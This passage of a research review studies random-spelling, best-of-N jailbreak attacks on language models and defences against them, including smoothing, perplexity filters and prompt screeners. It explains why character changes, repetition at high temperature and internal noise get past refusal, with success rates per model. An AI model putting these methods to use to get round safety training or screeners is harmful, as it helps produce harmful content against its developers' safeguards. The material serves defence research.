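| Mistral 7B | 65.3% | 91.6% | 89.8% | 90.6% | 95.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 41.3% | 87.3% | 63.1% | 68.5% | 78.4% |
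| Zephyr 7B | 85.6% | 98.0% | 94.7% | 96.4% | 98.0% |

For Llama 3, 25 plain attempts at temperature 1 succeeded on 44.9% of requests, compared with 35.6% for character-level variants under greedy decoding. An attacker who can set the temperature therefore gains more from raising it than from making character-level changes, at least over 25 attempts. Character deletion was the main exception to the general pattern, adding 4.0 percentage points to the plain rate at temperature 1 on Llama 3, 6.2 on Llama 2 and 6.7 on Phi 3 Small.

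How character-level changes compare with plain repetition depends on how many answers the judge must flag. A plain prompt counted as a success with one flagged answer in 25, while character-level variants needed two or three. If one flag is enough for both, character-level changes beat plain repetition on five of the eight models. But that rule favours the altered prompts, since the judge makes more mistakes on them. With the correction for judge errors applied earlier to the defended models, the two methods practically tie on Llama 3, at about 47% for plain repetition and 45 to 47% for character-level variants.

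Strings placed after the prompt needed only one flag, the same threshold as the plain prompt. They did worse than plain repetition on every model, so the thresholds can't explain that result.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

The requests and the number of attempts probably account for much of the disagreement. The commercial models refused nearly all of the HarmBench requests on the first attempt, while the small open models complied with 14 to 86% of the milder SORRY-Bench requests. Two hypothetical requests show why this matters:

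- Request A is very well protected in plain wording, with a success rate of 1 in 10,000. One in 100 of its altered versions succeeds in 30% of attempts, and the others never do, so the average altered attempt succeeds 0.3% of the time.
- Request B succeeds in 5% of attempts in plain wording and in 3% of attempts when altered.

| | Plain, 25 attempts | Altered, 25 attempts | Plain, 500 attempts | Altered, 500 attempts |
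|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request A | 0.2% | 7% | 5% | 78% |
| Request B | 72% | 53% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Repeating a prompt unchanged works better than altering it in a 25-attempt test where most requests are like B. Altering it works better in a 500-attempt test with many requests like A, because repeating a prompt that almost never works adds little, while each new version might work.

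Hughes and colleagues also garbled their prompts much more heavily. No published experiment appears to have varied the models, the number of attempts and the strength of the alterations one at a time, so it is unknown how much each contributes to the disagreement. In Hu and colleagues' test of circuit breaking, altered requests worked better than unaltered ones, which supports the idea that alteration matters for well-protected models.

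### Temperature and altered spelling as sources of variation

Hughes and colleagues also ran the full attack at temperature 0, where almost all the variation between attempts comes from the prompt. With up to 10,000 attempts, the success rate was 0.7 percentage points lower than at temperature 1 for Claude 3 Opus and 27.7 points lower for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Repeating plain prompts 500 times at temperature 0 rarely succeeded. Altered spelling can therefore replace random decoding almost completely on some models, while on others the attack relies heavily on both.

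In Vega and colleagues' experiments, the character-level success rate was higher at temperature 1 than under greedy decoding on six of the eight models, and practically the same on Llama 3.1 and Zephyr. These results don't support their suggestion that developers could reduce the risk by not letting users choose greedy decoding, since sampling "typically makes the model responses safer". Sampling did reduce the advantage of altered prompts over plain ones, but mainly because plain prompts succeeded more often.

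An attacker can also combine the two sources of variation by sending each altered prompt several times. Biroli proves that, for a fixed total number of attempts, this never works better than using a new random variant each time. Suppose half of the variants of a request succeed in 20% of attempts and the other half never do. Ten attempts with one random variant have a 45% chance of at least one success, because half the time the chosen variant never works, while ten attempts with ten different variants have a 65% chance. The proof compares random variants only with each other, so it doesn't show whether they work better than the plain prompt.

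### How often a successful prompt works again

If altered versions of a request differ in how well they work, a version that has succeeded once should succeed again more often than a new one. Hughes and colleagues tested this by resending each successful prompt 100 times. At temperature 1, text prompts produced a harmful answer again in about 30% of attempts on average, ranging from 15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

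For a single request, the expected repeat rate is

average of *p*² over all variants ÷ average of *p* over all variants

where *p* is a variant's success rate, because variants with a high *p* are more likely to be among the successes. If every variant had the same *p*, the repeat rate would simply equal *p*. For the hypothetical request A, the average *p* is 0.3% but the repeat rate is 30%.

The result for Claude shows that some variants of a request work better than others. Of the requests that succeeded against it within 10,000 attempts, only about 43% did so within the first 50. If all variants worked equally well, the other 57% would have repeat rates of a few per cent at most. The average repeat rate could then reach only about 45%, even if the faster requests succeeded on every attempt, which is hardly plausible. The measured average was 46%.

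Chance in decoding still affects whether a prompt succeeds. At temperature 0, most of the prompts that had succeeded at temperature 1 worked either almost every time or almost never, and the average repeat rate across the six models was 33%. Many of these prompts must therefore have a refusal as their most probable answer, and succeeded at temperature 1 only because sampling picked a less probable one.

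A developer who reruns a successful attack prompt once and gets a refusal learns very little about whether the model has changed. If the prompt works on 30% of repeats, an unchanged model refuses 70% of the time, and refuses five times in a row in 17% of cases. At the same rate, an attacker who tries the prompt ten more times has a 97% chance of getting at least one more answer.

### Explanations for the effect of spelling

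Several explanations could account for why some altered versions work, and more than one may be right. The evidence for them is uneven:

| Explanation | Status for random spelling changes |
|---|---|
| Altered versions of one request differ widely in how often they succeed | Tested on commercial models, by resending successful prompts |
| Splitting words into unusual tokens weakens refusal | Partly tested, with unaltered spelling on one request and with deliberately chosen splits |
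| The resulting token sequences are unlike those in the safety training data | Conjecture |
| Small disturbances shift an internal state on which refusal depends | Tested for noise added inside models; consistent with the data for spelling |
| Preference training makes refusal sturdier than supervised fine-tuning does | Conjecture; the supporting evidence concerns optimised suffixes |

### From a changed letter to different tokens

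Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. To build one, a developer starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large body of text, recording each merge in order. To tokenize a new word, the software splits it into characters and applies the merges in that order. The table shows this process for "plants" and "plnts", using an invented list of five merges. Real lists have tens of thousands.

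| Merge | "plants" | "plnts" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | p, l, a, n, t, s | p, l, n, t, s |
| n + t | p, l, a, nt, s | p, l, nt, s |
| l + a | p, la, nt, s | p, l, nt, s |
| la + nt | p, lant, s | p, l, nt, s |
| p + lant | plant, s | p, l, nt, s |
| plant + s | plants | p, l, nt, s |

The correct word becomes one token and the misspelled word becomes four, none related to plants. A model can still work out the intended word from the pieces and their context. But if its safety training contained few misspellings, it may have learned to link refusal mainly to the usual tokens of harmful words.

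The effect of a typing error also depends on the tokenizer. *TokSuite* (2025), which compares how tokenizers affect model behaviour, found that tokenizers that keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to typing errors. Tokenizers that use smaller pieces split a misspelled word more like the correct spelling. These tests measured performance on ordinary tasks, so they support the idea that fragmentation disturbs a model but don't show that it weakens refusal.

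*Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) separates the effect of tokens from that of spelling by changing only how the text is split into tokens. "Plants" could go into the model as "pl" and "ants", for example. The experiment used one request for malicious software and three models, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. For each distance from the usual split, it sampled 16 alternative splits and generated 32 answers to each. The usual split tended to get the lowest compliance scores. Unusual tokens can therefore raise compliance even when the spelling is correct, although one request is limited evidence for a general claim. Someone typing into a chat service could not do this directly, because the service's own tokenizer splits the text.

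*Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (2026) examines the steps between fragmentation and a harmful answer. It measures a refusal signal at the first token of the answer, and this signal depends on roughly the last 30% of the model's layers. An optimiser then chose changes that fragmented the words most relevant to safety. The signal collapsed on 80 to 100% of the HarmBench prompts that the models had refused, but only 48% of those collapses led to a harmful output. Fragmentation can therefore remove the early refusal signal, but about half the time something else still prevents a harmful answer. Because an optimiser chose the changes, these rates are weak evidence of how often random errors have the same effect.

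None of these experiments compares the successful prompts with a model's actual safety training data. The claim that the prompts work because they lie outside that data remains a conjecture, though the evidence on tokens makes it more plausible.

### Character changes, inserted strings and stronger noise

The hypothesis predicts that scattered errors will work better than a block of random characters of the same total length, because they break more words. The table shows the average gain over the plain prompt across the eight models that Vega and colleagues tested with 25 variants and greedy decoding.

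| Kind of change | Gain with the chosen thresholds | Gain if one flag is enough |
|---|---|---|
| String after | 8.0 points | 8.0 points |
| String before | 7.7 points | 7.7 points |
| String inside | 7.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Character-level | 15.2 points | 23.3 points |

With the chosen thresholds, character-level changes raised the success rate about twice as much as inserted strings did, as the hypothesis predicts. In a smaller test on GPT-4o, the success rate was 34.9% with unchanged prompts. Deleting characters added 9.3 percentage points, and the next best change added 5.3.

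The results for strings inside the prompt are harder to interpret. With the chosen thresholds, breaking a word in the middle of the prompt was no better than adding a string at either end. When one flag was enough to count as a success, it gained almost twice as much as adding a string after the prompt, although the judge's false positive rates for the two were nearly the same. Possibly, a string inserted at a random place only occasionally breaks a word that matters for refusal. It would then succeed in just one or two of 25 attempts, too few to meet the three-flag threshold.

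Results with stronger changes also fit the hypothesis. When Vega and colleagues raised the amount of change from 5% of the prompt's length to 7.5% and 10%, character-level changes tended to succeed more often, while inserted strings succeeded about as often as before. More scattered errors break more words, whereas a longer inserted block still leaves most words whole. But these results also fit other explanations, because more errors hide more of the harmful words from any mechanism that detects them and make the prompt less like ordinary text.

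Broken words can't be the whole explanation, because strings added before and after the prompt broke no words and still gained about 8 points. On Mistral, a string after the prompt gained 20.7 points, about the same as random character editing. Under greedy decoding, even an irrelevant change can alter the response of a model that is nearly tied between refusing and complying. Such near-ties would be more common in models with little safety training. Mistral and Zephyr, which had no explicit safety training, showed the smallest relative difference between the two kinds of change, but Vicuna, which also had none, was more like the safety-trained models.

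Hughes and colleagues looked for patterns in the successful alterations by showing models lists of successful and unsuccessful prompts and asking them to describe each. The descriptions revealed no meaningful difference. It is therefore less likely that a simple rule determines which alterations work, but a model reading a list of garbled prompts might well miss a pattern in how its own tokenizer split them.

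### Noise inside the model

If refusal depends on a narrow balance inside the model, disturbing the model's internal state should weaken refusal even when the prompt stays the same. Shahani and Scheutz added noise at every layer and found this effect in most of the models they tested, with the rate of harmful output rising by up to 27% while the text remained coherent. They looked for noise levels that changed the results without making the output unreadable, so the experiment shows that such levels exist for these models, but not that refusal always fails before the output becomes unreadable.

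They also found that a reasoning model kept the overall structure of its mathematical arguments under moderate noise. It solved 4 of 15 competition problems without noise and an average of 3.2 to 4.2 at the three lowest noise levels. But the model answered 71% of the harmful prompts without noise, so the result can't show that its refusals were more fragile than its reasoning.

Qwen 2.5 7B was an exception. As the noise increased, it went straight from coherent refusals to incoherent or empty output. Shahani and Scheutz suggest its additional stage of reinforcement learning as a possible reason. However, Biroli got occasional unsafe answers from the same model by adding noise only to the embeddings, with a typical success rate of 1.2% per attempt according to his main judge. Answers that rare are easy to miss with few attempts per request, so Qwen 2.5 may be less exceptional than it seems.

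Quantization, which rounds a model's weights to make it smaller and cheaper to run, also disturbs the model. When Vega and colleagues rounded Llama 3's weights to 4 bits each, the success rate rose by only 1.1 points on plain prompts but by 14.9 points on character-level variants. A small disturbance can evidently flip the answers to many variants of a prompt without changing the answer to the plain prompt. The effect varied by model, with hardly any change on Llama 2 and Zephyr. In an example with milder rounding, the original Qwen 2 7B refused every variant shown, while the rounded version complied with one of them.

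### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues (2024), whose work Shahani and Scheutz summarize, found that models will stop refusing if one removes a particular direction from their internal workings, with little loss of general ability. For an internal state *h* and a refusal direction *r* of length 1, removing the direction means replacing *h* with

*h* − (*r* · *h*) *r*

where *r* · *h* measures how far the state points along *r*. This is the weakness that Coalson and Hong designed fail-closed alignment to repair. A spelling change might work by reducing *r* · *h* by accident, but the removal experiments don't test whether it does.

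Biroli comes closer to testing this. He trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state, to predict which random variants of a request would succeed most often. The probe used the state at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. On requests it had not been trained on, it explained 67 to 76% of the differences between variants for Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen chat models, but only 19% for Gemma 2 9B. Much of a variant's chance of success is therefore already determined once the model has processed the prompt. The probe worked best 80 to 95% of the way through the layers, which is consistent with the late refusal signal in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*.

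A probe only finds a correlation, so he also changed Qwen 2.5 3B's internal state at the prompt directly. Moving the state along the probe's direction raised the success rate from 6.1% to 15.6%, and moving it the opposite way lowered the rate to 2.5%. Moving it the same distance in a random direction made little difference. But these moves were far larger than the natural differences between variants. A move the size of those differences had only about a thirtieth of the effect that the correlation would predict, so shifting the state along this one direction at one layer does not reproduce the effect of switching variants.

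Changing the variant itself worked much better. The variants in this experiment were random noise in the embeddings, and Biroli adjusted the noise slightly to raise or lower the probe's reading by about as much as it normally varies.

| Adjustment to the noise | Success rate at temperature 1 |
|---|---|
| Towards refusal | 2.2% |
| None | 5.6% |
| Towards compliance | 16.4% |
| In a random direction, twice as far | 5.9% |

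The adjustments changed the noise by less than 2% of its size. Whether a variant succeeds can therefore depend on a tiny part of the noise, which would explain why attackers need many random draws and why the successful draws have no obvious pattern. The absolute rates are too high, because most of the main judge's flags on this model were wrong. With the stricter HarmBench judge, the rate without adjustment was 0.7%, but adjustments still moved it in the expected directions.

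These interventions used embedding noise, which shifts every token slightly, whereas a typing error replaces a few tokens with different ones. A direct test would measure the same internal direction on thousands of misspelled prompts, then restore it in the ones that get past the model's refusal. If the model then refused those prompts, that would be good evidence that spelling changes work by the same mechanism.

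### Training methods and resistance to optimised suffixes

The way developers teach refusal may also affect how easily it breaks. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy compared models that learned to refuse through preference training with models that learned through supervised fine-tuning alone. Several of the models with only supervised fine-tuning looked almost as safe on plain requests as the preference-trained ones. One of them, a Llama 2 base model trained on the answers of Llama 2 7B Chat, gave fewer harmful responses on average than the preference-trained Starling 7B.

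Suffixes optimised with 100 steps of GCG raised the success rate by at least 40 percentage points on the fine-tuned models but did not raise it on Llama 2 7B Chat or Starling. The model trained on Llama 2's answers had learned to copy its refusals but had not acquired its resistance to these suffixes.

Preference training itself probably didn't make the difference. The preference-trained models also differed from the others in their data, and people had extensively tested several of them by trying to break them. In the one controlled comparison, Meade and colleagues trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data with each method, and the two versions were about equally easy to attack. The researchers suspect that the model or the data set was too small for preference training to work properly.

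Resistance to optimised suffixes also doesn't guarantee resistance to random variants. Suffixes optimised on other models had almost no effect on Llama 2 7B Chat, but in Coalson and Hong's test of Llama 2 7B, random variants succeeded on nearly every request.

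## Comparison with defences that need no retraining

Developers can also make a chat service safer without changing the model's weights. They can add instructions to the system prompt, clean up what users type, compare the model's answers across several copies of a prompt, or have another model screen the prompt. These measures only work where the developer controls the software around the model. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave them out, but the effects of fine-tuning are already in the weights they download.

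### Safety instructions in the system prompt

Vega and colleagues repeated their test on eight small open models with a system prompt that Meta wrote for Llama 2. The prompt instructs the model to be helpful but safe, to avoid harmful or illegal content, and to explain the problem if a question makes no sense. The table gives the success rates for one attempt with the unmodified harmful request and for 25 character-level variants of it, again under greedy decoding.

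| Model | Plain, no system prompt | Plain, safety prompt | Character-level, no system prompt | Character-level, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 65.3% | 29.6% | 85.7% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.6% | 9.1% | 35.6% | 17.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 15.1% | 4.2% | 28.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0% | 8.2% | 21.0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 46.7% | 37.8% | 65.8% | 56.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 41.3% | 25.6% | 59.9% | 40.7% |
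| Zephyr 7B | 85.6% | 62.4% | 96.2% | 83.9% |
| Phi 3 Small | 16.7% | 20.0% | 36.9% | 40.7% |

The gap between plain and altered prompts remained on every model. For Mistral, the safety prompt removed 55% of the successes on plain prompts but 39% of those on character-level variants. For Llama 3, it removed 61% and 50%. The log-odds of success again fell by similar amounts on plain and altered prompts, by 1.5 and 1.7 for Mistral and by 1.1 and 0.9 for Llama 3. The pattern was much the same as for circuit breaking, so the gap is not specific to fine-tuning. It may arise largely because each plain prompt was tried once and each altered prompt 25 times.

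On Llama 3, a few sentences of instructions did about as well as circuit breaking, which left attack success rates of 9.4% on plain prompts and 16.0% on character-level variants. On Mistral, circuit breaking was far more effective than the instructions. Vega and colleagues did not combine the two defences.

With the safety prompt, Phi 3 Small complied with 15 more of the 450 plain requests than it did without the prompt. A prompt written for one model may not suit another, and Vega and colleagues did not look for the best wording for each model. They also suspect that services are more vulnerable when customers can replace the system prompt.

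### Cleaning up or filtering the prompt

Vega and colleagues suggest spelling correction, paraphrasing, retokenization and perplexity filtering as low-computation defences against random augmentation, but they did not test them. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested the last three against GCG suffixes. Their results show what each method does to a prompt, but are only indirect evidence of how well it works against random typing errors.

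A spelling corrector would turn "ne!ghbour" back into "neighbour" before the model read it. If it always recovered the original text, every variant would become the same plain prompt, and the attacker could only repeat that prompt. That would have helped a lot on the commercial models that Hughes and colleagues tested, but little on several small open models, where repeating the plain prompt worked about as well as altering it. A real corrector would also make mistakes, and it might leave an inserted string such as "k%7Q" alone because it resembles no word.

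In paraphrasing, another model rewrites the whole prompt, which should remove both misspellings and stray strings. When Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase prompts with GCG suffixes, the attack's success rate against Vicuna 7B fell from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for plain requests. For Guanaco 7B, it fell from 96% to 33%, close to the plain rate of 31%. Alpaca 7B complied with 95% of plain requests, and paraphrasing only reduced the attack's success from 96% to 88%. So paraphrasing can undo an alteration, but it can't make a model refuse a request that it would answer in plain wording. The paraphrasing model sometimes refused to rewrite a harmful request, which gave some extra protection.

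Paraphrasing removes the attacker's random spellings, but if the paraphraser samples its wording at random, as in this experiment, each repeated attempt still reaches the model in a new form. Jain and colleagues also found that paraphrasing made answers to ordinary instructions 10 to 15% worse.

Retokenization leaves the text unchanged but splits it into smaller tokens by randomly skipping some of the tokenizer's merges. This can break up an optimised suffix that depends on particular tokens. With 40% of merges skipped, GCG's success fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but did not fall on Falcon 7B. Compliance with plain harmful requests rose from 6% to 11% on Vicuna and from 31% to 33% on Guanaco. Jain and colleagues conclude that these models are worse at refusing when a harmful prompt is split in unusual ways. Retokenization is therefore a poor candidate for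 defending against typing errors, which may work by causing this kind of split. Jain and colleagues suggest using random splits during fine-tuning, so that the model learns to refuse harmful prompts that are split this way.

A perplexity filter looks for text that a language model finds improbable. For a prompt of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, each given the tokens before it,

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*)

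Measuring perplexity over short windows should detect a short inserted string or an isolated error more easily than measuring it over the whole prompt. Suppose the tokens of an ordinary 40-token prompt alternate between probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, giving a perplexity of 2.8. If a typing error reduces one of the 0.25s to 0.0001, the perplexity of the whole prompt rises only to 3.4, because the other 39 tokens are normal. Over a ten-token window around the error, it rises to 6.2. Errors scattered through the prompt should raise its overall perplexity too.

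Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench, so the filter flagged only strange text, whether or not it was harmful. It caught nearly every GCG suffix, but it also flagged an average of 6% of ordinary instructions, or 9% with windows of ten tokens. The rate would presumably be higher for people who type carelessly, and an attacker whose prompts were blocked could make fewer changes. Jain and colleagues consider blocking this many harmless prompts untenable and suggest applying other defences to flagged prompts instead. A service could, for example, paraphrase only those prompts.

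### Voting over altered copies

Smoothing uses random changes as a defence. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) describe the following procedure:

1. Make several copies of the user's prompt and randomly change a fixed percentage of the characters in each.
2. Have the model answer every copy.
3. Check which answers comply with a harmful request.
4. If more than half comply, return one of those answers. Otherwise, return one of the others.

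The method relies on the fact that most small changes to a suffix optimised by GCG stop it from working. In some tests by Robey and colleagues, changing 10% of a suffix's characters cut its success rate to below 1%.

This is compatible with an attack that also uses random changes, because the defence and the attack start from different prompts. An optimised prompt already succeeds, so a random change will probably spoil it. A plain harmful prompt usually fails, so a random change can hardly make it less successful and will occasionally make it work. The attacker also needs only one compliant answer, while the defender needs most answers to be refusals. Vega and colleagues point out that their success measure has the same mathematical form as SmoothLLM's vote. Both check whether the share of compliant answers exceeds a threshold, which is between 0% and 8% for their attack and 50% for the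 defence.

Suppose the smoothed system makes ten randomly altered copies of every prompt it receives, and each copy has the same independent chance of getting a compliant answer.

| Chance per copy | 25 attempts, no smoothing | One attempt, smoothing | 25 attempts, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72% | 0.0003% | 0.007% |
| 30% | Almost 100% | 4.7% | 70% |
| 60% | Almost 100% | 63% | Almost 100% |

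Voting almost eliminates the rare failures that a best-of-N attack exploits, but it doesn't help against a request that already succeeds more often than not. So in theory, smoothing should work well against random augmentation when the model refuses most variants. The calculation is optimistic because variants differ, and an attacker might find one that still works after the defence has changed it further. The changed copies would then succeed together.

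Robey and colleagues tested smoothing against GCG, PAIR and two other attacks, but not against simple random augmentation. As Vega and colleagues note, the evaluation also counted only the one answer the system returned for each prompt, so it does not show how well the defence works when an attacker keeps sending new prompts.

Later methods make the copies differently. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces character noise with rewrites that preserve the meaning, and uses a trained component to choose among them. This avoids adding typing errors to everyone's prompts. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) compares a new variant with both earlier methods on three open models, including the older Llama 2 7B.

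Smoothing takes a lot of computation because the model has to process every prompt several times. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as impractical for real services. Robey and colleagues had earlier argued that a single extra query can reduce an attack's success up to twentyfold, although they acknowledged some loss of quality on ordinary tasks.

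Blocking a prompt if a judge considers any altered copy of it unsafe would favour the defender more, because the defender, like a best-of-N attacker, would need only one success. Vega and colleagues describe an earlier method that does this with copies made by erasing random parts of the prompt. But false alarms accumulate in the same way. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless copies, with independent errors, checking 25 copies of each prompt would block 22% of harmless prompts.

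### Screening prompts with another model

*Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) tested a screener directly against random augmentation. Before the chat model sees a prompt, a language model judges whether the prompt is dangerous to answer or looks like an attempt to trick the system. The screener makes this judgement 25 times with Llama 3 8B and 5 times with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the system blocks the prompt if more than a third of the verdicts are "yes".

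| Prompts | Number | Blocked by Claude | Blocked by Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 159 | 100% | 98.7% |
| Altered, successful in Hughes and colleagues' tests | 1,045 | 100% | 100% |
| Altered, successful on Llama 3 8B | 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Altered, unsuccessful on Llama 3 8B | 1,000 | 99.5% | 100% |
| Altered, not sorted by result | 1,590 | 99.94% | 99.94% |
| Ordinary harmless prompts | 250 | 0% | 0.4% |

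As a screener, Llama 3 blocked 998 of 1,000 altered prompts that it had answered as a chat model. It evidently detected something wrong with them, but this doesn't prove that it detected the harmful request behind the misspellings. Its instructions also told it to look for tricks, and garbled text looks like one. Armstrong and colleagues think the alterations may have made prompts more suspicious, since the Llama screener missed two of the plain harmful requests.

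The low rate of false alarms is inconclusive because all 250 harmless prompts had normal spelling. A screener that blocked every garbled prompt would do equally well on this test, but it would also block harmless prompts from people who type badly. As with R2D2, the test should have included harmless prompts with the same alterations.

The block rates are also per prompt, and an attacker can send thousands of prompts for each request. Armstrong and colleagues expect the screener to stop a constant share of prompts, about 99.7%, which would make the attack some 500 times harder without changing the slope of its power law. But the misses were spread unevenly across requests. Of the seven altered prompts that got past Claude, three were variants of one very short request and two of another.

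Their replication of the attack allows a rough estimate of the success rate over many attempts. Llama 3 complied with 26,946 of 795,000 altered prompts, 5,000 for each of the 159 requests. If the Llama screener missed 0.2% of these successes, about 54 would get through. These could all come from a few requests or each from a different one, so the attack could succeed at least once on up to 34% of requests. That is still far below the 94% that Hughes and colleagues measured on an undefended Llama model with up to 10,000 attempts. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on two missed prompts, and the 95% interval for the miss rate corresponds to between 5 and 194 successes.

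Zhang and colleagues found in 2026 that the share of single attempts a defence stops does not predict how many requests it still blocks after repeated attempts. A defence that stopped 99.8% of attempts failed on 12 of 100 requests under repeated attempts, while one that stopped 95.6% failed on 10.

Screening answers as well as prompts could block some of the attacks that prompt screening misses. On its own, a Llama screener that checked answers instead of prompts blocked only 760 of the 1,000 successful attacks in Armstrong and colleagues' replication. But it blocked the answers to all three prompts that either prompt screener had missed.

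More recent evidence shows how much a screener's instructions matter. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o mini to screen text for prompt injection. It compared instructions from two automatic tools that aim for the best average performance, GEPA and MIPROv2, with instructions from its own method, CRISP. CRISP accepts instructions only if it can show statistically that the screener will miss no more than a chosen share of attacks, here 10%. An attacker then sent up to 100 variants of each attack, with character noise and other surface changes.

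| Source of instructions | Attacks missed, one attempt | Attacks missed, repeated attempts | Harmless inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPROv2 | 37% | 80% by 40 attempts | 88% |
| GEPA | 33% | 80% by 100 attempts | 90% |
| CRISP | 2% | At most 7% up to 100 attempts | 58% |

An attack counted as missed if the screener let at least one variant through, whether or not the model behind it would have complied. Screening prompts is also a different task from refusing harmful requests. Still, the two looser screeners had the same gap between single and repeated attempts as the fine-tuned models.

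The strict instructions worked well against the repeated attack, although CRISP's statistical guarantee covers only single attempts. They also blocked 42% of harmless inputs, which few services could accept. A newer model may offer a better compromise. With GPT-5.4 mini as the screener and the same 10% limit, CRISP's instructions missed 1% of attacks on single attempts and blocked 22% of harmless inputs. However, Jawad and colleagues ran the repeated attack only against GPT-4o mini.
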